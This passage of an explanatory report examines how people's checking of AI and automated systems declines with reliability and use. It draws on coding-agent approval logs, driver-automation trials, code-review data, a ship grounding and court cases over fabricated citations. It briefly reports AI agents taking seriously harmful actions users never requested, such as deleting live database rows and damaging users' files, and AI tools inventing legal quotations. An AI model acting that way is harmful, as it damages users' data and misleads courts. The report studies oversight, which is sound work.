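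In the first block, where the AI was right nine times in ten, people using it did worse than the AI alone would have, as the recruiters did with the 85% AI. Later, those who answered first became less confident in their own judgements, although these were no less accurate. This drop in confidence began before their trust in the AI fell. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Testing that would require another group with a lower advertised figure. Everyone also went through the blocks in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed.

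### Short sessions, low stakes and frequent errors

Because recruiters were randomly assigned an AI, the recruiter experiment is good evidence that an AI's accuracy, together with what people are told about it, affects how long they look at an application. But the task was short. Even at the slowest group's pace, all 44 applications would take only about 22 minutes. On the scored applications, recruiters with the 75% AI spent 12.5 seconds longer than those without AI in the first half and 7.8 seconds longer in the second. Their advantage in right decisions stayed at about three points, so they may have become more efficient rather than less careful. Two halves of one session can't show whether the extra attention would level off or disappear after a month.

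Low stakes in experiments probably make people rely on AI more than they would at work. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which the AI's advice was usually wrong. When participants earned nothing for accuracy, those with access to the AI got 9.2% of answers right, compared with 27.5% for those without it. Paying participants for accuracy led them to consult the AI less and overrule it more. Kokje and colleagues also warn that their participants had little reason to scrutinise the AI, because mistakes had no consequences for them. But most of these experiments leave out the deadlines and other tasks people have at work, and the simulator studies suggest that competing tasks make monitoring worse.

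None of these experiments measured how well people catch errors that occur less than 1% of the time. The recruiters with the perfect AI believed it was wrong in fewer than 1% of cases, but they spent no less time on each application than recruiters with the 85% AI. If that holds elsewhere, the time people spend checking may reach a minimum well before an AI becomes nearly perfect. But the perfect AI made no errors, so the experiment couldn't measure how many these recruiters would have caught.

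Ordinary sessions are too short to measure how often people catch rare AI errors, as with rare targets in image searches. If an AI were wrong 1% of the time, 72% of recruiters would see no errors in 32 applications. One solution, borrowed from the simulator experiments with a single failure, would be to give each person 99 right recommendations and one wrong one. This would take each person about half an hour, and 200 people would be enough to estimate the catch rate to within about seven percentage points. A proposed experiment would also use 200 people, to test how runs of correct AI answers affect checking in a simulated phishing-detection task. It had no results when it was described in May 2026.

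## How checking changes with repeated use of deployed systems

The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment used their AI for less than half an hour, but people who use an AI at work may do so for months, and its developer can often log what they do. Such logs cover far more real work than any experiment, but most record only how often people approved, interrupted or commented on something, not how often they should have.

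### Auto-approval and interruptions in a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on logs from Claude Code. When Anthropic collected them, the tool asked before each action by default, but users could turn on full auto-approval and let it run. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them did so in about 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the tool more. They stopped it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work Claude does before it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.)

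Anthropic interprets the rise in auto-approval as a change in how users check, rather than a decline in checking. New users approved each step, so they rarely needed to interrupt, while experienced users let the tool work and stepped in when something went wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives less weight to the interruptions, and concludes that experienced users give the tool more freedom without intervening much more often.

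Separate interruption rates for sessions with and without auto-approval would help to settle this. The switch to auto-approval could explain the whole rise from 5% to 9% only if new and experienced users alike interrupted at a rate of about 1% when approving each step and about 21% when using auto-approval. If the real rates are closer together, experienced users must also be interrupting more than new users who work the same way, which would be better evidence that they are watching.

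More interruptions per turn may not mean closer supervision, though, because experienced users' prompts may lead to longer turns. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an expert's prompt led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice's. Expertise in that paper means knowledge of the task rather than experience with the tool, but if experienced and new users of Claude Code differ by as much, experienced users would interrupt 0.75 times per hundred actions and new users once.

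Many interruptions have nothing to do with errors. In 32% of the interruptions in Anthropic's sample, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, the user had all the help they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves.

The most experienced users are also unusual. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. They may have preferred auto-approval from the start. Some of the rise may also come from people finding out that they could change the default setting.

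Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the tool's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A tool that fails less needs less correction, so the drop in interventions has to be compared with the drop in failures, which depends on the starting success rate. If the rate doubled from 20% to 40%, failures fell by a quarter, and staff intervened less per failure than before. If it started above about 28%, they intervened more per failure; a doubling from 40% to 80%, for example, would have cut failures by two-thirds. Even if the starting rate were known, the comparison would be rough, because the interventions come from all sessions and the success rate only from the hardest tasks.

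### What people do with permission prompts

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans (see the opening section). They may check plans more carefully, or they may just often prefer another approach. Anthropic's study of expertise found that people make about 70% of the planning decisions in a typical session but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. They may be focusing on the decisions where they can contribute most.

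Users seem to refuse individual commands less often than they used to. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported a 93% approval rate. If Anthropic measured both rates the same way, refusals have fallen from 7% to 3%. Claude Code may have been proposing fewer bad commands by then, or users may have been reading them less.

The approval rate also leaves out people who have stopped answering prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that automatically approves some shell commands. For 43% of users, the rule covered any script in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. People who made these changes have reduced their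 checking far more than someone who approves 97% of prompts.

People's own accounts suggest that trust is only part of why they check less. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) interviewed and surveyed software practitioners about permission decisions. Some had given up reviewing the information in permission prompts because they were short of time, tired or faced with too much of it. The paper warns against taking repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, because people may approve out of habit or to get on with their work.

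Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is more useful than the approval rate, because every tester faced a command they should have refused. The share who refused it fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the test was about dangerous commands.

The fall from 17% to 5% may overstate the effect of fatigue, depending on how Anthropic timed the dangerous command. Anthropic says only that the command came partway through each session, not whether the timing was random. If it always came halfway through, testers who clicked quickly would tend to have seen more prompts by then, and they might have missed the command whenever it appeared.

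Random timing would not fully solve this problem, because only people whose sessions ran past 50 prompts could meet the command that late. A fair comparison would include only those people and randomly give half of them the command early on. The automated check that later replaced the prompts blocked about the same share of commands at every session length, so an alternative explanation, that the late commands were harder to recognise, looks unlikely.

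### Drivers and partial automation

Partial automation steers a car and keeps a safe distance, while the driver is supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent 29 people a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The researchers used video to measure how often the drivers ate, groomed themselves, handled a phone or did something else that occupied their eyes and hands while driving on highways. Volvo updated its partial automation system, Pilot Assist, twice during the project, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before both updates, group B between them, and group C after both.

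| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| Distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
| Distracted driving manually, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| Distracted driving manually, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18.0 |
| Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 7.9 |

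No driver's software changed during their four weeks, so a better system can't explain the rise in groups A and B. Compared with their own manual driving, drivers in both groups were less distracted with Pilot Assist at first and more distracted later.

These figures come from very little driving. Group B's 24.7% is about nine minutes of distraction in 36 minutes of driving, which a couple of meals eaten at the wheel could account for. Group A's overall increase in distraction was not statistically significant, but the share of time its drivers had both hands off the wheel rose significantly, from 0.5% to 6.2%. Group B's drivers kept a hand on the wheel almost all the time, even with their distraction, so hands on the wheel don't guarantee attention to the road.

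Group C was distracted for about a third of the time from the beginning. Its drivers had the newest software, did more highway driving and received training that stressed the system's benefits, whereas the earlier training had stressed its limits. They also used Pilot Assist for an average of two hours in the first fortnight, compared with 10 to 15 minutes for the other drivers. They may therefore have changed in the same way within their first few days, which a comparison of fortnights would not show.

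*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, an earlier study of ten people driving the same model, also found that drivers became more disengaged the longer they used Pilot Assist. They were no more disengaged with adaptive cruise control, which leaves the steering to the driver, than in manual driving. But IIHS, the US road-safety institute that ran the research, reports in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* that people who often used cruise control in a second model, the Evoque, looked at or picked up their phones more as they got used to it.

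Drivers can also learn to satisfy a monitoring system without paying attention. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a trial in which 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla for a month. The car gave a reminder when it sensed no force on the steering wheel, and escalated the warning if the driver didn't respond. From the first week to the fourth, reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26% and escalations fell by 64%. The drivers had learned how quickly they had to respond, and they looked away from the road and took both hands off the wheel more often around the reminders. The drop in escalations was therefore not a sign that they had become more attentive.

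Not all the evidence points to less attention. The AAA Foundation's *A multi-method approach to understanding drivers' experiences and behavior* tested people the same way before and after a period of everyday driving with partial automation. Their mental workload was higher with automation than without, which may mean they were paying more attention to the road. They may also have found supervising the car tiring, or tried harder because they were in an experiment. However, the UK government's research review, *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, reports lower attention than in manual driving.

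Unlike these trials, *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the automation fails, using a simulator. The 45 participants each made five 25-minute city drives, a day or two apart. For 22 participants, the car handled everything until the last drive. For the other 23, it announced five times per drive that it had reached a limit and that the driver had to take over. Near the end of the fifth drive, the car did not respond to a speed-limit sign and headed for a construction barrier without warning. Drivers had nearly six seconds from the sign to the barrier.

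Eight of the 22 drivers whose car had always handled the driving itself came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and two of them crashed. Of the 23 drivers who'd had to take over regularly, four came that close and one crashed. The groups were small, so this difference could be due to chance, but the second group also reacted significantly faster. Experience with a less capable car, whose limits were announced, seems to have kept people more ready to act.

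Every driver experienced the failure on the fifth drive, so the experiment can't show that they would have done better on the first. The gaze data give only weak evidence of change. Drivers in both groups looked away from the road about 20% of the time in every drive, perhaps because the car warned them if they looked away for more than five seconds. Among drivers whose car handled every situation before the failure, individual glances away from the road seemed to get longer up to the fourth drive, though Nkusi and colleagues did not test that trend statistically. The glances got shorter again in the fifth drive, when drivers may have suspected that the last session would include a surprise.

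### Code reviewers and clinicians

Programmers usually propose a change to shared code as a *pull request*, which a reviewer can approve, comment on or send back. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people over about seven months in 2025, each of whom reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI coding agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half, and the share of pull requests sent back for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers and fell for 28%.

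Reviewers also wrote fewer comments on specific lines of code, with the average falling from 1.01 in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Comments tended to fall most among the reviewers whose approval rates rose most. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that reviewers were inspecting the code less, and that the trend is better explained by habit than by a justified rise in trust.

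The number of comments is only weak evidence of how carefully reviewers check. A comment usually marks something the reviewer has found wrong, so the number of comments depends on the number of errors caught, e × d, and not on the catch rate alone. A 22% fall could mean that reviewers caught a smaller share of the errors, or that the agents made 22% fewer errors. Better code would also lead reviewers to approve more, even if they checked just as carefully.

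Yu and colleagues offer several checks, but none rules out that the agents' code improved. Approval of pull requests written by people fell over the same months, which shows that reviewers had not become more lenient generally, but the same contrast would have appeared if the agents had improved. The agents' pull requests did not get smaller, but size is a poor guide to quality. Reviewers who dealt with several agents became more approving of Copilot, Devin and Codex by similar amounts, so one agent's improvement is unlikely to explain the trend, though all of the agents received updates that year.

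The most relevant check is a separate regression for each reviewer that predicts approval from both the number of reviews done so far and the date. Approval rose with experience for 65% of reviewers and with later dates for 46%, which favours experience as the cause. However, each reviewer's experience grows over time, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, so most of the individual regressions could hardly separate the effects of experience and date.

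The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This suggests that reviewers' backlogs were growing, and a reviewer with a long queue has good reason to spend less time on each item. But the figure includes waiting time, so it doesn't show whether people read faster or slower.

Exposure to AI code doesn't necessarily remove people's distrust of it. In a survey of 239 reviewers, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 64.9% said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than those written by people. Those who had reviewed more AI code had only a slightly smaller trust gap, with a correlation of −0.13. The survey asked each person only once, so it can't show whether their trust changed, and some people may review a lot of AI code because they already trusted it. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) followed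 students as they used GitHub Copilot for ten days. Their trust rose on average. They said that seeing correct suggestions raised it and wrong ones lowered it.

Studies of clinicians over time are scarcer, and mostly record whether they accept the AI. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, some clinicians at Kenya's Penda Health said they were sceptical or afraid of an AI adviser at first. Their trust and use grew with training and support from colleagues, and as the tool became easier to use. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, a trial with 20 patients, specialists adopted about 70% of an AI's dosing plans at first and more when they reviewed its plans again at least two weeks later. That increase is an improvement if the plans were good, but neither study shows whether clinicians became worse at spotting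 bad advice.

### Separating the possible causes

Checking could fall over several months because of fatigue, what people have learned about the system, a change in who uses it, or an improvement in the system. These causes call for different remedies, and if checking fell because the system improved, it may not need a remedy.

Fatigue should fade after a break. If the testers who refused 5% of dangerous commands late in a session had come back the next day and refused 17% again, the likely cause would be tiredness or the vigilance decrement. If they had still refused only 5% at the start of the new session, that would suggest they had learned something that lasted. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't distinguish fatigue from learning. Companies could at least check their logs to see whether refusals and reading times recover at the start of each session.

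Measuring what people learn over months requires a record of how they behaved before. Stapel, Happee and colleagues had drivers spend a month without automation, then two months using it as they liked. Reagan and colleagues' trial used manual driving as a similar baseline. This comparison is imperfect because drivers choose when to switch the automation on. If they come to use it only on quiet roads, they may be more distracted with it but in no more danger.

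Average checking can fall even if nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose 50 careful users check 60% of outputs and 50 others check 20%, for an average of 40%. If 30 of the careful users stop using the tool, the average drops to 31%. New users can have a similar effect, and Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Researchers can avoid this problem by following a fixed group, and by comparing people who later left with people who stayed, over the period when both were using the tool.

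Improvement in the system is the hardest cause to exclude. Anthropic found that the longest turns, roughly one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, so the company argues that better models can't be the only reason. But improvement could still produce smooth growth, because people may take weeks to notice a better model, and the product around it improved daily.

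The kind of work people use AI for also changes. Anthropic reports that between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled, to 20%. People may check a slide deck differently from a bug fix, so the average amount of checking could change even if they checked each kind of work the same way as before.

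Planted errors deal with both problems because researchers can use the same ones in the first month and the sixth. In a single week, so that everyone is using the same version of the system, they could plant the same errors at random points in the sessions of people with one month's experience and people with six. Any difference between the groups would come from experience or from the kind of people who stay for six months. Testing the newer users again five months later would help to separate those explanations.

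### Whether more errors got through

Of these datasets, only the tester experiment shows misses becoming more common with use, and it covers a single session. The refusal rate fell by more than two-thirds, but the share of dangerous commands that people let through rose only from about 83% to 95%, because they had caught few to begin with.

The closest measure of outcomes over months is the success rate of Anthropic's staff on their hardest tasks, which rose as they intervened less. This is consistent with the tool's improvement outweighing any loss of checking. However, Claude judged success from the record of each session, so it could have counted a session as successful despite a bug that nobody had noticed.

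Other records include errors that people missed, but don't show a trend. Anthropic re-examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Among the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, comparable in severity to deleting rows from a live database. Because the review covered only flagged sessions, the rate across all sessions is presumably much lower.

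*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of AI agents damaging users' files and found that user review had played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt gave too little information for a sound decision, and a few reports fell into both groups. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Reading such a prompt more carefully would not help. The reports don't record how often agents worked without damaging anything, so they can't show whether people were missing a growing share of errors.

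Researchers could use existing GitHub records to test whether code reviewers let more errors through as they check less. Projects keep a history of repairs and reversals, and researchers could often trace these back to the pull request that introduced the fault and the person who approved it. If the pull requests that experienced reviewers approve need more repairs than those they approved as beginners, less checking is probably letting more errors through. If they need fewer repairs, the reviewers may have been right to check less.

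## What an uncaught error costs

Most of the experiments so far count every missed error equally. That may understate the danger if each error a very accurate system makes does more harm. Total harm can then grow even when an upgrade lets fewer errors through, as the opening section showed.

Each error might do more harm, for four plausible reasons. The remaining errors may be harder to notice, and people may find them later, when other work already depends on them. People may give a trusted system more tasks and more important ones. The people who have to repair the damage may also be out of practice.

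### Three cases with an official record

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995. About 52 minutes later, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver began estimating the ship's position from its heading and speed, a method that ignores wind and current. Wind and sea slowly pushed the ship west, and it ran aground the next evening near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles off its route. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt, but the grounding caused about $2 million in damage and about $5 million in lost revenue. These figures come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

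When the GPS receiver lost the satellites, it chirped for one second, and from then on its small screen showed that the position was only an estimate. The officers read coordinates off that screen every hour and did not notice. The ship also had a receiver for Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system. That receiver gave the right position at the site of the grounding, but the second officer, who was on watch at the time, did not use it to verify the GPS. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers twice that afternoon and found them about a mile apart, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking. It suggested that the officers may have thought this unnecessary after three and a half years of reliable GPS.

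In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California employment case, a lawyer filed an appeal brief in which AI tools had invented 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases. He missed them because he had not read the cases, according to the court's opinion, reproduced in *Current AI ethics opinions and other authorities* (2025). Mixon writes in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* that the lawyer had used ChatGPT to improve the brief and then checked it with three other AI systems. The court fined him $10,000.

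Rudy Renfer, a government lawyer, accidentally saved another document over a brief he was writing for *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina. He testified that he panicked and used AI to catch up. The new brief misdescribed real cases and attributed invented quotations to them, and he filed it without checking. The other side noticed the errors. By the time the court publicly reprimanded him in May 2026, Renfer had lost his job of 17 years.

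Only the ship's officers had long experience of a reliable system. The AI tools in *Noland* got 91% of the quotations wrong, so the errors missed in that case were common, not rare. Renfer's explanation was haste, which can stop people from checking even a system they don't trust.

Case reports like these don't show how often errors occur. The NTSB did not count the voyages on which the same equipment kept ships from running aground, and courts do not count the AI-drafted briefs that contain no mistakes. The *Fivehouse* court listed eight decisions on similar conduct from 2024 to 2026, but that number depends on how many lawyers use AI and how often somebody looks up their citations. Accidents also happened with older methods. Det Norske Veritas, which sets standards for ships, began working on bridge design in the 1970s because human error was causing so many groundings and collisions.

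Case reports also overrepresent errors that caused harm. If the cable had come loose on a day when the wind blew the other way, there might have been no accident to investigate. And if investigators looked only at errors that cost more than $1 million, the average cost of the errors they studied would be above $1 million, however reliable the system was.

Tests of AI tools measure how often the tools make errors, but not the harm those errors cause. *The Institutional Window* cites evaluations in which two specialised legal research tools hallucinated 17% and 33% of the time, and general-purpose models 58% to 88%. These were older models. Those rates and a handful of court fines aren't enough to work out the average cost of an error.

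### Errors that are harder to notice

When something blocked the *Royal Majesty*'s GPS signal, the map on the radar display used to jump around, and a loud alarm usually sounded. The cruise line moved the antenna in February 1995 to reduce these episodes, and the crew complained much less afterwards.

The NTSB explains why the failure in June set off no alarm. The alarm compared the GPS position with one that the autopilot calculated from heading and speed. Once the GPS receiver had lost the satellites, it calculated its position the same way, from the same instruments, so the two positions agreed while both moved steadily away from the true one. Less than two hours before the grounding, the display still showed the ship within 200 metres of its route.

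The ship fits the claim well because frequent, obvious faults became rarer and a silent one did the damage. But removing the obvious errors does not by itself make the others more expensive. In the opening section's example, a checker caught eight glaring errors and missed two subtle ones, and developers then fixed the eight. Suppose an escaped error costs $100 and a caught one costs nothing. The fix raises the average cost per error from $20 to $100, but the total stays at $200 because the same two errors escape and do the same harm.

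Subtle errors add to the total if the new system makes some that the old one did not, or if people take longer to find them. Most evidence on whether newer AI does this is anecdotal. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reports that users miss errors in plausible citations and mostly correct summaries, but it gives examples and no rates. One example is a Yale study of first-year medical students, in which AI-drafted notes often left out important details such as how long symptoms had lasted. An omission leaves nothing that looks wrong, which may be why people in one simulator experiment overlooked an automated system's misses far more often than its false alarms. The Yale students generally maintained the quality of their notes, though, perhaps because they wrote their own first and used the AI's drafts only to revise them.

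Whether a checker notices an error also depends on how they check. Most of the invented quotations in *Noland* were attributed to real cases, so confirming that each case existed would have caught few of them. Searching each opinion for the quoted words would have caught them all. One quotation contained the phrase "frivolous litigation tactics", but the court found that neither "frivolous" nor "tactics" appears anywhere in the cited case. Renfer cited page 296 of an opinion that ends on page 295.

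These errors were easy to miss when reading the brief, but looking up the citations would have easily exposed them. The opposing side in *Noland* apparently missed them too. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025), it did not tell the court about the false citations, and the court declined to award it legal fees despite finding the appeal frivolous.

### Errors that people find late

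The *Royal Majesty* drifted off its route by about half a mile an hour on average. The drift did no harm in the open ocean, and for most of the voyage the crew could have corrected it at almost no cost with a small change of course. Noticing the drift before the ship reached the shoals would have avoided nearly all of the $7 million cost.

Near Bermuda, the GPS and Loran-C positions normally agreed to within a mile, so an hourly comparison would probably have exposed the fault after two or three hours. More generally, if someone checks independently every hour, an error lasts half an hour on average before discovery. If they check only once a day because the equipment has been reliable, it lasts 12 hours. If the position error grows by half a mile an hour, its average size at discovery rises from a quarter of a mile to six miles, even though the equipment fails no more often. Less checking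 can therefore increase the harm from each error as well as the number of errors missed.

According to the NTSB, the officers also had several chances to notice the error on the last evening. The chief officer was expecting a buoy at the start of the shipping lane and assumed that a radar target was that buoy, without seeing it himself. The target was probably a different buoy, far to the west, that happened to appear at the right time. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain he had, partly because the GPS showed the ship on track. He also did nothing when lookouts reported unfamiliar lights and then blue and white water ahead. A depth alarm could have warned him perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding, but it was still at its harbour setting, which effectively turned it off.

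Discovering an error late does not always do much harm. No ruling in *Noland* or *Fivehouse* relied on an invented authority. The *Noland* court could have dismissed the appeal because of the false citations, but it decided the case on its merits and ruled against the lawyer's client for unrelated reasons. In *Fivehouse*, the district court found the brief's legal arguments valid despite the fake quotations.

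The consequences in *Fivehouse* grew mainly because Renfer hid the cause. When the court first ordered him to explain, he blamed a clerical error and an unfinished draft. He did not admit using AI until he was questioned at a hearing, and the court cited his lack of candour as one reason serious sanctions would ordinarily be justified. The head of his office also required every lawyer there to take two courses on professional conduct. An honest first answer would probably have avoided much of this, however accurate the AI was.

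Published research has clearer cases of later work building on an error. *Flow-by-Flow* describes how the World Health Organization paused its testing of hydroxychloroquine in a major trial in 2020 because of a paper whose data nobody could verify. The journal later retracted the paper. AI errors now get into published research too. About one in twenty papers accepted after peer review in 2025 at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, two computer science conferences, contained at least two references that were probably hallucinated. This figure doesn't show whether anyone relied on those references.

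### More work resting on the same system

Greater use of a system mostly raises the number of errors rather than the harm each one does. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 applications a month and wrongly approves 4% of them, resulting in 40 harmful approvals. If applications then triple to 3,000 and better screening halves the error rate to 2%, harmful approvals rise to 60. To keep them at 40, the agency would have had to cut its error rate by two-thirds.

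The 2% in that example is what remains after review. The result is worse if only the raw error rate halves and the same staff have to check three times as many applications. Suppose, as in the earlier reading-time example, that each minute of checking finds about 39% of the remaining errors. Reviewers who used to spend three minutes on an application missed 22% of errors, but with one minute they miss 61%. The number of harmful approvals then rises about fourfold, even though each application contains half as many errors.

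Patent offices provide some evidence for this squeeze. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research which found that when a promotion gave examiners fewer hours per application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

The same paper collects evidence that AI increases volume. Among more than two million preprints, authors who adopted language models increased their output by 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on their field and background. To keep their total errors from rising, they would have had to make 19% to 47% fewer per paper. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI drafting. These increases probably come more from faster writing than from better accuracy, so an equally fast system that was no more accurate might have had much the same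 effect.

More harmful approvals can also be an improvement, depending on what would otherwise have happened to the extra applications. If another agency would have handled the extra 2,000 with a 4% error rate, the two agencies together would have made 120 harmful approvals instead of 60. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that where errors can do severe harm, the absolute number of consequential failures is what counts. That supports limiting volume only if the extra applications would otherwise not have existed or would have gone somewhere safer.

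A single error does more damage when more of the work depends on the system that made it. On the *Royal Majesty*, the GPS receiver supplied positions to the autopilot and the radar map. The captain had his officers plot the ship's position by hand every hour, apparently as a check. Because they took the coordinates from the GPS, the plot always agreed with the map, and one loose cable disabled both the navigation and the main check on it.

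AI can also take over the checking. The lawyer in *Noland* relied on three AI systems to find a fourth one's mistakes, but the 21 invented quotations still reached the court. An estimated 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, were entirely AI-generated. If similar models write and review a paper, they may miss the same errors.

There is weaker evidence that people give a trusted system more important tasks. Claude Code's users have moved from fixing broken code towards writing and data analysis, but a report is not necessarily more important than a bug fix. Shipping provides a closer example. By 1995, several organisations that set standards for ships had published rules or guidelines for bridges run by one officer, with no separate lookout. The *Royal Majesty* had two lookouts on duty, and they reported the lights and the discoloured water. Without lookouts,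 an officer depends even more on the navigation system. But the change was also made to save money on crew, so it does not show that reliability alone led people to trust the equipment with more.

If people choose what to check by how much an error would cost, the average escaped error can cost less as errors become rarer. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of output, in which an escaped error costs $10, $100 or $1,000, and a check costs $2 and catches 80% of errors. When 10% of outputs contain errors before checking, the $100 and $1,000 outputs are worth checking. At 1%, only the $1,000 outputs are. Because people stop checking the $100 outputs but still check the $1,000 ones, the average cost of an escaped error falls from about $164 to $141. With only the $10 and $100 outputs, it would rise from $25 to $55. Whether the average escaped error costs more as errors become rarer therefore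 depends partly on which outputs people stop checking first.

### People who are out of practice

Bainbridge argued that operators lose the skill to take over when they no longer practise. The *Royal Majesty* accident is weak evidence for this. The ship's second officer had only trained on the bridge system for three weeks, on the job and in routine conditions, and the NTSB thought he probably had very little experience of malfunctions. But he had been a licensed officer since 1984, and the steps he left out were basic seamanship, such as checking a second receiver or looking further ahead on the radar. He seems to have skipped them because he saw no need for them, not because he had lost the skill. When the ship veered off course, he switched to manual steering at once. The captain ordered a hard turn minutes later, but the ship ran aground before the helmsman could respond, and by then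 even a well-practised crew might have been too late.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after they had begun using AI for other procedures. The share in which the doctor found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to *The Institutional Window*, although each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. That is 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000 examined.

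The study was observational, and critics have disputed in published letters that AI caused the fall. A before-and-after comparison cannot easily separate lost skill from other changes. For example, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or doctors may have used AI for the patients they thought most likely to have them. The paper also carries a correction that restores a variable missing from the original analysis.

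Even if AI did cause the whole drop, the effect on the overall detection rate depends on how often doctors work without AI. If the AI is unavailable for one procedure in a hundred, a six-point drop in those procedures lowers the overall rate by 0.06 points. If doctors still do half of all procedures without AI, it lowers the overall rate by three points, though a gain in the other half might offset this. The study did not measure how well doctors catch the AI's own misses, which is the skill a checker needs.

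*The Institutional Window* also contains the model of practice from the section on formal models. With π for the AI's failure rate, φ for what people learn from each failure they work on and γ for what they forget with each case they leave to the AI, they keep their skill only if h, the share of cases they actively work through, satisfies

h ≥ γ / (φπ + γ).

Suppose a person learns fifty times as much from one failure as they forget by leaving one case to the AI, so that γ/φ = 0.02. The required share is then 17% at a 10% failure rate and 67% at a 1% rate, as the middle column of the table shows. The right-hand column assumes that people also learn from cases the AI gets right, but only a tenth as much as from its failures.

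| AI's failure rate | Share of cases needed, learning only from failures | Share needed, learning a tenth as much from correct cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 10% |
| 1% | 67% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 17% |

A little learning from correct cases removes most of the effect. *The Institutional Window* acknowledges that such learning would lower the required share, and says the amount of learning is the most valuable quantity to measure. It assumes this amount is small because the inexperienced radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues did so badly when the AI suggested the wrong answer. But that experiment measured how people judged images with a suggestion in front of them, not what they learned from reading images over months.

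The ratio of forgetting to learning matters as much. In the paper's calibration for radiology, γ is slightly larger than φ, so the required share is 92% even with a 10% failure rate. The paper bases the rate of forgetting partly on the disputed colonoscopy study and describes its values as orders of magnitude, not estimates. The finding that people need more practice as AI gets better is therefore more reliable than any particular percentage.

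The model also doesn't cover whether practice is worth its cost. Suppose that people who keep up their skill can rescue the cases the AI gets wrong, and that people who don't practise can rescue none. With γ/φ = 0.02 and learning only from failures, practice is worthwhile at a 10% failure rate if a rescue is worth more than 1.7 times the extra cost of working through a case. At a 1% failure rate, a rescue has to be worth 67 times that cost, because people must practise on four times as many cases to be ready for a tenth as many failures. An employer may then reasonably let the skill fade and accept that the rare failure will be expensive to repair.

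## Attempts to keep people checking, and how well they worked

If a missed error would do enough harm, an employer will want people to keep checking even when the system is rarely wrong. The employer can plant errors in the work, pay people for the errors they find, hold them accountable for checking, train them, redesign what they see, or give them less to check. Each remedy suits some causes of missed errors better than others, and researchers have tested only a few of them on people who review AI output.

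### Planted errors

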